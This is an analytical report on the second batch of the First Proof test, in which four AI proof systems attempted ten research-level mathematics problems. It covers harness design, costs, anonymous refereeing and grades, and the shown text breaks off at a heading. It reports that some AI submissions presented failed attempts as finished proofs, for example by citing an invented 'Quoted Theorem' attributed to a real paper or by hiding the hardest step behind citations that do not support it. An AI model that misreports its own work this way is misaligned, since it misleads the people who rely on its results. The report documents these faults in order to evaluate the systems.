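System C was the simplest. For each problem, First Proof ran the model at its highest reasoning setting and sent it one prompt, written by Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI. The prompt asked for a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations, and told the model to work very hard and not to return until it had such a proof. It did not mention that the model could submit a partial result.

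The other three systems were harnesses. The UCLA team, whose principal investigators included Terence Tao, built system B on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl of Princeton built Momus on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

ProofCouncil's developers have described their system in the most detail. They also created *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of proof problems written by research mathematicians. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a loop between an "author" and a "critic", both ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting, with web search and the ability to run code. The author maintains three files: the proof, a bibliography, and notes on ideas, partial results and failed attempts. In each round, it revises them using the critic's latest comments and marks whether the proof is ready. The critic then looks for gaps and errors in the new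 version.

The critic normally remembers earlier rounds so that it can track whether the author has fixed a fault, but this memory makes it less independent, so the harness clears it every three rounds. When the critic accepts a proof, a second critic with no history audits it, and the problem counts as solved only if the second critic accepts the proof too. On Problem 10, the regular critic accepted drafts in seven rounds, and the second critic rejected all of them. The referees still received a proof for Problem 10, because the loop also ends when it runs out of rounds, money or time.

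The author can send questions to the council that gives the system its name or to a coding agent with computer algebra software. The council consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The three models answer without seeing each other's replies. In the test, the coding agent searched the literature and found counterexamples to some claims in the author's drafts.

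The critic is unlikely to notice when the author has misread a problem, because it shares the author's reading. The team had tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and received expert feedback on 21 of the outputs. Two of those outputs correctly solved an easier problem than the one intended.

### What the runs cost

Systems A and B cost 27 and 41 times as much as system C. System C never cost more than $16 on a problem. System A's costs ranged from $36 on Problem 9 to $951 on Problem 4, where the referees rejected its proof. Abouzaid told Howlett he worries that mathematicians' grant proposals will need large budget lines for tokens.

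Momus's logs recorded tokens but no charges, so the editors calculated its cost from Google's list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The total was $1,014. Momus produced about twice as many output tokens as systems A and B together.

These sums cover only the test itself. The ProofCouncil team had already run its system on 33 problems (the 30 from researchers and three of Erdős's) at about $213 each, or roughly $7,000 in total, more than twice the cost of the ten First Proof problems. The team used those runs to fix bugs and adjust prompts, and it raised the maximum number of rounds from 10 to 200 before the last of them. Costs had fallen by the third batch, in October, when ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and OpenAI's entry $36, both with newer models, according to First Proof (2026).

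### Technical failures and the comparison between systems

Three of the four systems had technical trouble. On Problem 6, system A received repeated server errors from OpenAI's API until the harness timed out. System A produced nothing for that problem, so the referees had 39 submissions to grade instead of 40.

System C's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, and nobody recorded how long it took. Abouzaid and colleagues do not say what had gone wrong the first time. The retry may also have run under different conditions, because its input token count rounds to zero, while system C used between 60,000 and 150,000 input tokens on each of the other nine problems. The prompt and the problem would fill far fewer tokens than that, so on those nine system C was probably also reading other material, such as search results.

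First Proof thus gave system C, but not system A, a second chance at Problem 6. There is a case for this, since the rules asked for a complete pipeline and handling server errors is arguably part of a harness's job, whereas system C had no code of its own to retry a failed call. If system C's first call returned nothing, the retry also didn't let anyone choose between two answers. But OpenAI's servers were at fault, and one of the error messages system A received included an invitation to retry the request. The editors thought it plausible that system A would have earned the top grade on Problem 6, since it did at least as well as system C on all the others. Schmitt and colleagues leave Problem 6 out of their analysis, which seems fairest.

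The errors in Momus's run are harder to account for. Its team reported signs that a timeout or a race condition (an error in which the result depends on which of several processes finishes first) had corrupted at least four calls. In some outputs, the part of the harness that coordinates the models had inserted "Disclaimer" statements. The editors do not say which problems these errors affected. Momus was also the only entry built mainly on Gemini, so its results do not show how much of its performance was due to the model, the harness or the errors.

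Three of the four entries were built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so First Proof mostly compared ways of using one model, with system C as the baseline. Gilbert had understood at the April workshop that everyone would use the same harness, which would have made it a comparison of models.

Even this comparison is rough, because each system ran only once and a model's answers vary from run to run. The systems' costs also differed widely. ProofCouncil's run cost as much as sending the whole set of problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro 27 times. Someone using ChatGPT that way would still have to find the best of 27 proofs for each problem, and much of ProofCouncil's budget goes to that kind of checking.

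### The systems that were left out

The rule about public models excluded some of the strongest systems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, names Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge who runs his own informal benchmarks, told Castelvecchi he would have enjoyed seeing the three big labs' internal models tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

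The organisers could have tested at least some unreleased models. Moskowitz reports that they turned down offers to test companies' internal models, though in the spring Abouzaid had still spoken of running models that were not public. Because First Proof would have sent the prompts, company staff could not have helped an unreleased model any more easily than a public one, so the worry about hidden human help does not justify excluding unreleased models.

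The organisers' main argument was about whom the test was for. Williams said that a public service for mathematicians had to test models they could use. Gilbert wanted to know whether the public could get the same results and at what cost. Others can rerun the published code to check the results of a public model, but not those of an internal one, which the company may change at any time, as OpenAI did during the first batch.

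This is a good reason for the rule, but it means the scores measure only what a mathematician with up to a few thousand dollars could get from public models at the end of May 2026. The labs were already further ahead. Earlier that month, an internal OpenAI model had solved an 80-year-old Erdős problem. Williams had also hoped that the second batch would help explain the gap between the public's results and the companies' in February, but a test without the companies' internal systems could not do that.

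The rule does not explain every absence. Google could have entered Gemini 3.1 Pro with a single prompt, and Anthropic could have done the same with Claude Opus 4.7, as OpenAI did with its model. Anthropic, which had donated to First Proof, did not enter the second batch but entered the third with a harness built on one of its public models, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

### Checking the run against Tao's list

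In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. He wrote that people announce successes and keep quiet about failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human scaffolding, the computing power used or the degree of contamination. He cited First Proof's second batch as a controlled test, though he had a stake in it as one of the people behind system B. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) credits the published material with letting readers inspect the results problem by problem, but nine of its authors also had a stake in the test. Anyone can still check the items on Tao's list against what First Proof published.

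The run's main strength was its reporting of failures. The entrants had agreed to publication before they saw any results. First Proof released every submission, including the bad ones, and reported the one that was missing. Companies could still avoid an embarrassing score by not entering.

Each system had one run, apart from the retry on Problem 6. During a "one shot" run, a harness may write and discard many drafts of a proof, and the logs record this work.

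First Proof published the prompt for system C and the code of the three harnesses, so readers can inspect the human scaffolding in them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a much less open release, in which OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in October 2026 but gave the prompts for only ten. The harnesses contain a good deal of human judgment about how to search for a proof, and ProofCouncil's team had refined its system with feedback from mathematicians, but all of that came before the test, on other problems.

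First Proof also gave each system's token counts and costs for every problem, except for system A on Problem 6. Momus's costs are estimates. For system C's retry, only the running time is missing. The costs are what a user would pay and do not show how much computing OpenAI or Google used to produce the answers.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth item to Tao's list, the lack of systematic comparison between models. Their benchmark gives every model the same budget of $300 per problem. The second batch gave every system the same problems and the same 24 hours but no common budget, so its comparison is only partly systematic. Adamczewski and Bloom think a controlled benchmark can address every item on the list except contamination. First Proof's logs do not record what a model read during training, so they cannot be used to rule out contamination either.

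## How the referees graded the proofs, 4 to 8 June 2026

Castelvecchi describes the second batch as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The referees had to check 39 proofs from the four systems, each up to 12 pages long. Howlett notes that peer review of a typical mathematical proof takes half a year or more, but First Proof's referees met for two days, 4 and 5 June, at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications. The grading ended on 8 June, and the editors published the results on 10 June.

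Williams told Howlett that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". One reason was the uneven detail in the proofs. According to Moskowitz, Srivastava said the referees had noticed an unusual pattern in some answers, with plenty of citations for routine steps and less detail for the most difficult parts. In a paper written by a person, the hard steps usually get the long passages, so the reader knows where to slow down. Here the referees often had to find the hard step themselves and then judge whether its few lines were enough. Some correct proofs were so clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Abouzaid listed the difficulty of checking the proofs among the batch's main findings.

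### Choosing the referees

The editors relied on the contributors to suggest referees, since they needed people who knew each problem's subfield. They confirmed 30 referees, three for each problem, and gave each submission to two or three of them, depending on how intricate it seemed.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every referee's recommendation next to the editors' verdict. Several people who wrote the paper helped build system B, so they had an interest in the results, but the list only restates what First Proof published. It shows three referees for each of 22 submissions and two for each of the other 17, for a total of 100 recommendations. On average, each referee graded a little over three proofs, or up to 40 pages of unfamiliar mathematics.

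The referees were assigned by problem, so they read several answers to the same question. A referee who had worked through one proof could check a similar one faster and recognise the same fault in it. One referee of Problem 1 quoted their own earlier report when a second submission left out the same papers. But a mediocre proof looks better next to a terrible one. Referees were supposed to grade each proof against a fixed standard, but some also ranked the submissions, and on Problem 7 they commented on which ones read most and least like a mathematician's work.

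### Hidden names on both sides

Each submission went to its referees under a random animal name, and only the editors knew which system had written it. The editors also left the referees' names off the published reports, and the organisers let no photographers into the meeting.

The arrangement resembles double-blind review at a journal, in which referees and authors do not learn each other's identities. A referee who knew that a proof came from OpenAI, or from a team that included Terence Tao, might trust it more than it deserved or look harder for faults. Anonymity also makes it safer for referees to criticize frankly. Gilbert adds some reasons specific to this project. The mathematicians at the April workshop did not want to be smeared on social media, and they did not want a well-known professor's involvement to lend extra prestige to the problems or the AI companies.

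Journals normally keep referee reports confidential, but Abouzaid and colleagues published these together with the editors' reasoning, as they had promised before the meeting. Readers can check the mathematics in the reports even though the referees are anonymous. The reports on Problem 3 contain an explicit counterexample to a lemma on which submission 3B depended. A referee of submission 4D pointed out that enlarging both boxes in the problem by a factor c multiplies one side of two key inequalities by c⁴ and the other side by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

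Despite the animal names, the referees could tell that a machine had written every proof. The editors did not mix in the contributors' own proofs, since those had gone through a separate and lighter check weeks earlier. A referee who distrusted AI, or who was easily impressed by it, could therefore apply that attitude to every submission. Nor does anybody know how the same referees would have graded human work under the same time pressure. Including a few human proofs would have given some idea, though specialists whom the contributors had suggested might have recognised them.

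The editors knew which system had written each proof, and they issued the final verdicts. Journal editors usually know who wrote a manuscript too, but here one of the entrants was also a donor. How much this mattered depends on how free the editors were to depart from the referees' recommendations.

### The four grades

The referees chose among four grades based on a journal's recommendations, and the top two were passing grades. Howlett reports that the organisers counted a proof as essentially right if its only remaining faults were small and easily repaired. Jiang and colleagues use the same standard.

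| Grade | Meaning | Passing? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | The proof is correct and complete, though the writing may be open to improvement | Yes |
| Minor revisions | The mathematics is correct but the citations or exposition need work, or there is an error or gap that a specialist could be trusted to repair | Yes |
| Major revisions | The strategy may be sound, but there is a flaw in how the proof carries it out, and fixing it requires significant work | No |
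| Reject | The proof follows a strategy that is not clearly salvageable | No |

Grading is hardest at the boundary between minor and major revisions, which is also the boundary between passing and failing. In February, Google DeepMind's assessors had disagreed about which side of that boundary Aletheia's proof for Question 8 fell on. Some of First Proof's referees asked the editors where the boundaries between the grades were.

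The editors answered with a test for any proof that contained a mathematical error or gap. The referee was to imagine asking a mathematician who knew the field to repair the proof. The grade was minor revisions if the referee would trust the repaired version without checking it, and major revisions if the referee would want to read it.

If a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero in one easy special case, any specialist would add a line to deal with that case, and the referee would not need to see it. If a proof asserts a central lemma without an argument, the referee would want to read a proof of the lemma before believing the theorem, even though the lemma may well be true and a specialist may well be able to prove it. The test replaces a vague question about the size of a flaw with a decision that referees regularly make.

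A proof could therefore be repairable and still fail. One referee of submission 10A recommended major revisions, though they thought that its approach was correct and that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix everything. The referees also imagined a person making the repairs, so a passing grade does not imply that the AI system could have fixed its own mistakes. At a journal, the author makes the minor revisions requested and the editor sees the result. First Proof's systems had no chance to revise, so when a passing proof contained an error, its grade depended on the referee's prediction that the repair would work.

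The test still depends on each referee's confidence, and Howlett calls the threshold "somewhat murky". It is also unclear when the referees learned of the test. The editors describe it alongside the referees' requests for clarification, so some referees may have started reading before they knew about it.

### Why a badly cited proof could pass

The editors also told the referees not to grade a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations were.

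This was more lenient than the grading Gilbert remembers the organisers describing at the workshop in April. As she understood it then, proofs had to cite correctly and credit everything properly. By June, a referee could record errors in citation or credit but could not fail a correct proof because of them.

The rule makes sense if the aim is to find out whether a system can prove a statement, because a proof without proper credit still establishes the result. But it means that "minor revisions" covers both proofs with correct mathematics but poor scholarship and proofs with a mathematical error or gap. The referees had to mark which kind they meant. Of the 28 recommendations of minor revisions in Jiang and colleagues' list, 17 are for scholarship alone and 11 are for a mathematical error or gap.

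It also separates a passing grade from journal acceptance, even though the grade's name comes from journals. The editors wrote that the missing attributions in submission 2A would probably have led to immediate rejection if a person had submitted it. The referees of submission 7B agreed that its arguments were correct but that it would not meet publication standards. Both submissions received a grade of minor revisions. The survey *From Solvers to Research* cautions that a verdict of minor revisions does not by itself mean that a proof is ready to publish.

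A proof could still fail if its exposition was bad enough, because the rule protects only comprehensible solutions. The editors set no standard for comprehensibility, which depends on the reader. The rules also did not specify how badly written a correct proof had to be to drop from essentially flawless to minor revisions. One referee of submission 1A recommended minor revisions for what were essentially expository concerns, while all three referees of submission 6C rated it essentially flawless, although one called it not well written. The difference between the two passing grades therefore means less than the difference between passing and failing.

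### What the referees wrote and how far they agreed

Besides giving a grade, the referees noted in their reports where a submission failed to cite relevant work, and where a citation was wrong, did not support the claim or referred to something that did not exist. They commented on the notation and the writing, compared the argument with the contributor's proof and with earlier papers, and pointed out ideas that seemed new. None of these comments had a separate score in the second batch.

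Referees could ask one another mathematical questions only for clarification, and the editors told them to make their own judgments. This was hard to do when they had gathered in one place to read the same proofs. The editors' summary for submission 8A describes the referees debating whether it deserved rejection or major revisions, and spending a lot of time on ideas for filling its main gap. The referees for submission 2C decided that a wrongly attributed result should not lower its grade, since the author could easily correct it from their comments.

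This discussion probably made the grades more accurate, because a referee who found a counterexample could tell the others. But when referees have talked, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, as journal referees usually do.

In Jiang and colleagues' list, the referees agreed on the grade for 30 of 39 submissions and were never more than one grade apart on the other nine. (The editors' summaries describe two of the nine, 1B and 1C, as unanimous, which would leave seven.) This is good agreement, but system D, the weakest entrant, inflates it. Nine of its ten submissions were unanimously rejected, and many had faults that were easy to see. Without system D, the referees agreed on 21 of 29 submissions.

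Nobody checked the referees' work, so the number of errors they missed is unknown. The closest thing to a second check comes from Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), including Abouzaid, who used the referees' reports to test automatic grading in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They left out one system because its proofs each contained too many errors, then kept only submissions on which the referees clearly agreed: 13 that needed major revisions or worse and three that were essentially flawless. This excluded every proof for which any referee had recommended minor revisions, which was almost half of the proofs from the remaining three systems.

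OpenAI's GPT-5.5 merged the referees' overlapping complaints into 24 separate errors. Barkallah and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 check the proofs using two methods. In the simpler method, it read the whole proof and listed its objections. In the other, it first rewrote the proof as self-contained pieces, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checked them one by one. A single run of the piece-by-piece method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the simpler method, and repeated runs raised that 66% to 71%.

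An AI checker of this kind would therefore have missed more than a quarter of what the human referees caught. About 23% of its objections in the single run matched nothing in the referees' reports. Barkallah and colleagues counted these as false alarms, which assumes that the referees had found every error. The referees had to read quickly, so a few of the extra objections may have been correct. The sample of three flawless and 13 flawed proofs is also too small to show how often the referees were wrong.

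### From several reports to one verdict

The editors read the reports and used the recommendations to reach a single verdict for each submission. They did not publish a formula, but readers can reconstruct much of their method from Jiang and colleagues' list.

When the referees agreed, the editors always adopted their grade. When two referees disagreed, which happened three times, the editors chose the lower grade. When three referees disagreed, which happened six times, the editors followed the majority in four cases. In the other two, they raised submission 7C to essentially flawless, although two referees had recommended minor revisions, and rejected submission 8A, although two referees had recommended major revisions.

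The editors therefore weighed the content of the reports as well as counting votes. Submissions 7C and 7D are the clearest example. Each received one recommendation of essentially flawless and two of minor revisions, but only 7C received the higher verdict. The published summaries suggest this was because one referee placed 7C among the two best-written answers to the problem, while 7D used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect.

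It would also have been better if the editors had seen only the animal names when making this decision, because then no one could suspect them of favoring a system. Submission 7C came from OpenAI and 7D from Princeton. No evidence suggests that this influenced the verdicts, and the difference in writing is enough to explain them.

The editors' discretion did not affect which of the 39 submissions passed, since a simple vote by the referees on whether each proof should pass would have given the same results. Both 7C and 7D passed, and 8A would have failed with either grade. The referees disagreed about whether a proof should pass only for 7B, where two recommended minor revisions and one recommended major revisions, and the editors followed the majority.

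### Who chose the referees and who paid them

The risk in letting contributors suggest referees was mostly that the grading would be too harsh, because the contributors had not written the proofs under review. A contributor who had spent months on a problem might prefer that a machine not solve it in a day, and might, even without meaning to, suggest colleagues with the same preference or the same attachment to a particular method. Journals often let authors suggest referees too, but the usual worry there is that authors will name people who are likely to be kind.

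The animal names do little to prevent bias against AI, since a referee who is hard on AI does not need to know which AI wrote the proof. The better safeguards are that the editors made the final selection, at least two people graded each submission, and referees had to give reasons for a rejection, which other specialists can now check. The rule on correct proofs also limited hostile referees, who could fail a proof only if they found a mathematical fault or found the proof incomprehensible.

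One referee for Problem 2 was apparently Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Submission 2B followed a recent paper of his without citing it, though it cited other papers on the subject, and the referee called it "pretty shocking" that "mine" was not among them. The editors acknowledged that readers could deduce this referee's identity but published the remark anyway.

Few people could be better qualified than Schwartz to check a proof based on his own argument. But he had a personal interest in who received credit for that argument, and he had said in his pre-registered statement how impressed he would be by a solution unlike his own. A journal would not normally ask someone who set a question to help judge rival answers to it. The editors do not say whether any other contributors graded answers to their own problems, and because the reports are anonymous, outsiders cannot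 find out unless another referee reveals it.

All three referees who graded submission 2B recommended minor revisions. If Schwartz was one of them, his annoyance about the missing citation did not lead him to recommend failing a correct proof, and the editors' rule would not have allowed him to fail it for that reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose technology was being tested, provided part of the funding through unrestricted donations that the editors had requested. Some of this money went to the referees as modest research funding, so OpenAI helped pay the people who graded its own model.

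Moskowitz reports that three academic institutes, including the Harvard center, and several foundations contributed alongside the companies. The First Proof Foundation releases full reports of its expenses. The referees could not deliberately favour a donor's system because they did not know which system was a donor's.

The referees could, however, have been too generous to AI systems in general. This would have benefited OpenAI the most, because three of the four systems, with 29 of the 39 submissions, were built on its model. Blinding would not have prevented such a bias, but the mood among the mathematicians makes it seem unlikely. Gilbert describes a good deal of "us vs them" feeling towards the AI companies at the April workshop, where participants urged one another not to join the companies or run their proofs through existing software. If the referees shared that feeling, any general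 bias is more likely to have made the scores too low than too high.

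## What the referees decided, and the cases that tested the rules

The editors gave 17 of the 39 submissions a passing grade, judging five essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected the other 19. ProofCouncil (system A) received passing grades on six problems, the UCLA harness (B) and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (C) on five each, and Princeton's Momus (D) on one. The table lists the verdicts that Abouzaid and colleagues published.

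| Problem | A, ProofCouncil | B, UCLA | C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | D, Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2, discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3, discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4, metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5, stochastic partial differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
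| 6, lattice theory | No submission | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7, combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8, matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9, algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| Passing grades | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

No system passed on Problems 4, 8 or 10, and at least one passed on each of the other seven. Systems B and C passed on the same five problems. Castelvecchi places the UCLA team second and OpenAI third, but there is no basis for that order in the verdicts. On Problem 7, system C spent $13 and received a higher grade than system B, which spent $480. ProofCouncil was the only harness that solved problems ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not solve on its own. These were Problem 3, at a cost of $712, and Problem 5, at $313.

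The contributors' estimates of difficulty were a poor guide to the results. Greene and McCoy had spent four to five months on the work behind Problem 6 and considered their argument rather novel. System C wrote an essentially flawless proof for $11 using the same general strategy, though one referee said it came "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Payne and Wang thought an advanced graduate student could solve Problem 8, but all four systems failed on it.

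Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas of the proof. This is truer of Problem 4 than of Problem 10, whose solution adapts a published argument about groups. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that some attempts lacked one last unexpected idea, which is the kind of failure the referees described in their reports on Problem 4. Schmitt said that other attempts had the right structure but did not work out the details, as the referees reported for Problem 10.

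### "Six or seven" and the C–

Howlett reported that the best system got six or seven problems basically right and that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five. He attributed the ranges to answers on the edge of the pass mark. The published verdicts suggest another explanation for ProofCouncil, which received six passing grades and lost a plausible seventh, on Problem 6, to server errors. A borderline grade would bring its total to seven only if submission 10A counted as a pass, and the referees wanted major revisions to that submission.

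Problem 6 may also explain the "four or five". Schmitt and colleagues leave that problem out and credit ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four of the remaining nine. Howlett gives a third range, of six to seven problems solved by at least one system. The missing submission doesn't affect this range, because systems B and C both solved Problem 6. The doubt is probably about Problem 3, where the only passing submission answered part of the question.

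Later reports give different numbers for how many problems ProofCouncil solved in the second batch. Castelvecchi gives six, without qualification. In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems in the third batch, two more than before, which implies seven in the second. The count of seven includes a proof nobody ever saw. The most exact description of ProofCouncil's result is six passes from nine submissions.

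The headline of Howlett's article gave AI a "C–". The article does not explain the mark, but in many American schools a C– starts at 70%, so the headline writer probably had seven out of ten in mind. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the seven problems are the combined total of four systems, not the score of any one of them. A school mark also suggests an exam on which a good student could get every question right, but few if any mathematicians could solve ten research problems from ten fields in a day. Each contributor had needed to solve only their own.

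Castelvecchi's headline, "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test", has a similar weakness, because no human took the test. The editors had collected problems that people had already solved, at least in part, and had checked in April that several current models could not solve them, so humans could hardly lose. The results show that public systems could prove a good share of such problems and often presented their failed attempts at the rest as finished proofs.

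### Partial answers

The inequality in Problem 3, about weighted sums of coin tosses, probably holds for every p up to 1/3, but the contributors had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

In submission 3A, ProofCouncil gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1/2 and between 1/2 and 1. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees thought the second family was new. Even values of k add nothing to it (2/8 is just 1/4), but 2/7, 2/9, 2/11 and so on were not covered before. These values are far above 10⁻⁴⁶. The largest, 2/7, is also above 1/4, the limit of the contributors' own method even if the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, the unsolved statement on which they had based it, were fully proved. Neither result contains the other, because the contributors covered a whole interval, however tiny, while ProofCouncil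 covered only isolated points.

All three referees judged the mathematics correct and novel, and recommended minor revisions. Their main criticism was that ProofCouncil had missed the connection the contributors valued most. ProofCouncil's central tool was a criterion about colourings which, after a trivial rescaling, is a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. If ProofCouncil had recognised this, it could have looked up Pokrovskiy's theorem and obtained the contributors' range as well.

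The referees read the rules generously here. The four grades describe how sound a proof is, and the editors published no rule for a sound proof of part of the answer. Journal referees don't face this problem because they judge the theorem an author chooses to state, but in First Proof someone else set the question. The First Proof referees seem to have accepted about as much as the contributors had managed, which is reasonable, since requiring the complete answer would have failed the contributors too. "Solved Problem 3" therefore does not mean that a system found every value of p.

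The other submissions for Problem 3 show why grading has to be based on full proofs. Systems B and C both reached the expected answer, that the inequality holds for p from 0 to 1/3 and at 1/2 and 1, but both relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. The referees refuted one of system B's lemmas. They also noticed that a slightly weaker version of one of system C's would prove a form of Csóka's conjecture, an open problem that is probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. A test that compared only final answers would have ranked these two submissions above 3A. Momus proved the case p = 1/k by repeating a published argument without crediting it, then conjectured that the inequality fails for all other values except 0, a conjecture that 3A refutes.

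Problem 4 shows how little credit a partial answer received when the contributor had a complete one. Larry Guth asked for a proof of a specific theorem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ProofCouncil's submission, 4A, went beyond the existing literature and included a clear statement that the main result was not proved. One referee recognised some of Guth's ideas in it but "not the most novel idea". The submission reduced the theorem to a complicated inequality, but the referees saw no reason to think the inequality was true or any easier to prove than the theorem, and they rejected the submission.

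### Missing steps covered by citations

Submission 4C received the same grade as 4A for much worse work. System C stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of Guth's own earlier paper, *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*. The paper contains no such statement. System C deduced the required theorem from this invented one in a trivial step. All three referees noticed. A specialist can catch this kind of fault quickly by opening the cited paper, but the proof looks short and tidy to a reader who trusts the reference.

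The fault in submission 5C was much harder to see. Problem 5 asks whether a heat equation with random noise and a very irregular extra term has at most one invariant distribution, a probability distribution over states that the equation leaves unchanged over time. System C claimed a complete proof. It correctly handled the existence of an invariant distribution, which is the easy part and was already known. For uniqueness, it cited a theorem about absolute continuity, a relation between two distributions in which every event with probability zero under the second also has probability zero under the first. System C quoted the theorem as if it applied from every starting state, but it applies only from almost every starting state, as measured by the given invariant distribution.

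The word "almost" matters because a second invariant distribution, if there were one, could be concentrated entirely on states to which the first gives probability zero, and the real theorem is allowed to leave out these states. By dropping the exception, system C assumed that this could not happen, which it needed to prove. It had called this the "key point" of its proof. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

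ProofCouncil did the missing work in submission 5A. In his statement before the test, Jonathan Mattingly, one of the contributors, had listed several classical methods that seemed to fail because the extra term is too irregular. One of them uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with the same process with a drift added. ProofCouncil first used Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, which controls a sum of many small random contributions, to prove an estimate of the irregular term's total effect. The estimate showed that this effect was small enough for an argument based on Girsanov's theorem to work after all. The distribution of the solution at any fixed time is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the invariant distribution of the simpler equation without the term. Uniqueness then follows by a standard argument.

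The contributors had also needed estimates from a sewing lemma, but they used them differently and proved a weaker intermediate property. All three referees rated 5A essentially flawless, although they wanted some undefined notation explained and Lê's paper cited where the lemma is used. Because Mattingly wrote his statement before the proof was known, readers can see without relying on hindsight that ProofCouncil made a method work that the contributors had thought unsuitable. Abouzaid told Howlett of a less surprising case, in which an AI system carried out a strategy that the contributors had thought of but considered too tedious.

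The referees of submission 8A had to judge a gap in the proof that nobody present could fill. Problem 8 asks whether an order-reversing symmetry of a matroid (an abstract version of linear independence) extends to a larger ordered set, and the answer is yes. Payne and Wang had predicted that an AI system would find it easier to construct the map than to verify that its outputs lie in the right set. ProofCouncil's proof failed because it did not justify a claim of this kind. It asserted that the objects in one of its equations were nested as required and called this a known fact, but one of its two citations proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant.

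The referees thought the "fact" was probably true, although nobody had published a proof, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. That puts 8A somewhere between the two failing grades, and the editors rejected it. System B's submission for the same problem also had serious gaps in two lemmas, but it had no serious citation problems. The editors gave it major revisions because they thought an expert could potentially turn its ideas into a complete proof with substantial effort. The mathematical difference between the two submissions is not obvious from the summaries, since the referees also had ideas for completing 8A. System C's submission for Problem 8 was a clearer rejection, because it treated easy material at length and then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph about standard arguments.

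The referees had more confidence in the strategy on Problem 10, which asks for a proof that certain operator algebras, assembled according to a graph, have a property called proper proximality. They agreed that ProofCouncil's approach in 10A was correct, but part of a central definition was missing, and the calculations that depended on it were confusing and unjustified. One referee thought that only a limited number of experts could understand the text. For 10C, one referee's recommendation fell between major revisions and rejection because the submission cited a paper for the main technical result without indicating how to apply it. Another said that two lemmas needed correct proofs, but did not recommend rejection because they found the rest of the strategy coherent.

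The referees gave both 10A and 10C a major revision. In practice, this meant that an expert could have used either submission as a plan, but neither was a proof. ProofCouncil spent $673 on 10A, and system C spent $8 on 10C. A mathematician who wanted only a plausible plan for this problem would have gained little by paying for the harness.

At least eight of the 22 failing submissions, including all five of system C's failures, replaced a central definition or the hardest step with a citation that did not support the claim or came with no explanation of how to use it. OpenAI's prompt may have contributed. It allowed a careful citation in place of a proof for any intermediate statement, so a model that could not prove a lemma could satisfy the wording by citing one. By contrast, five failing submissions from the other three systems included an explicit statement that they were incomplete.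 Such a statement saves a reader hours, but it did not affect the grade.

### A correct proof below publication standard

The rule that no comprehensible and correct proof could fail was meant for cases like submission 7B, which the referees judged correct but unpublishable. Sarkar's Problem 7 was to determine whether a space built from pairings of letters can always shrink to a point. All four systems found a counterexample and passed. It was Momus's only success. The answer is easier to check than most of the others because one example settles the question, and a standard calculation confirms that the example works.

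Most of the differences between the four grades therefore came from the writing. In 7A, ProofCouncil showed that the space in its example is equivalent to an ordinary sphere. This is more than the question requires, and a referee described it as the approach most topologists would choose. System C calculated the homology of the space, which counts its holes, but did not say which of several standard frameworks it was using. The referees had to work that out before they could check the calculation. One referee of Momus's proof objected to the phrase "it structurally mandates" in front of an inequality. None of the systems drew a figure, although mathematicians in this area would expect one.

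System B's 7B was the worst written of the four. It was far too long and cited two standard textbooks for well-known facts in a way that suggested one of their authors had discovered a basic theorem. It also used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees guessed that it referred to a condition in the problem statement, and with that meaning the proof was correct.

That guess matters because the editors' rule protects a proof only if referees can understand it. First Proof's referees couldn't ask the author what an undefined term meant, as a journal referee can, so they supplied the meaning that made the proof work. This was fair here because they knew the problem well and its statement included the condition. In a longer argument, where a term could have several meanings, doing the same could lead referees to accept a faulty proof.

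### How far the referees agreed

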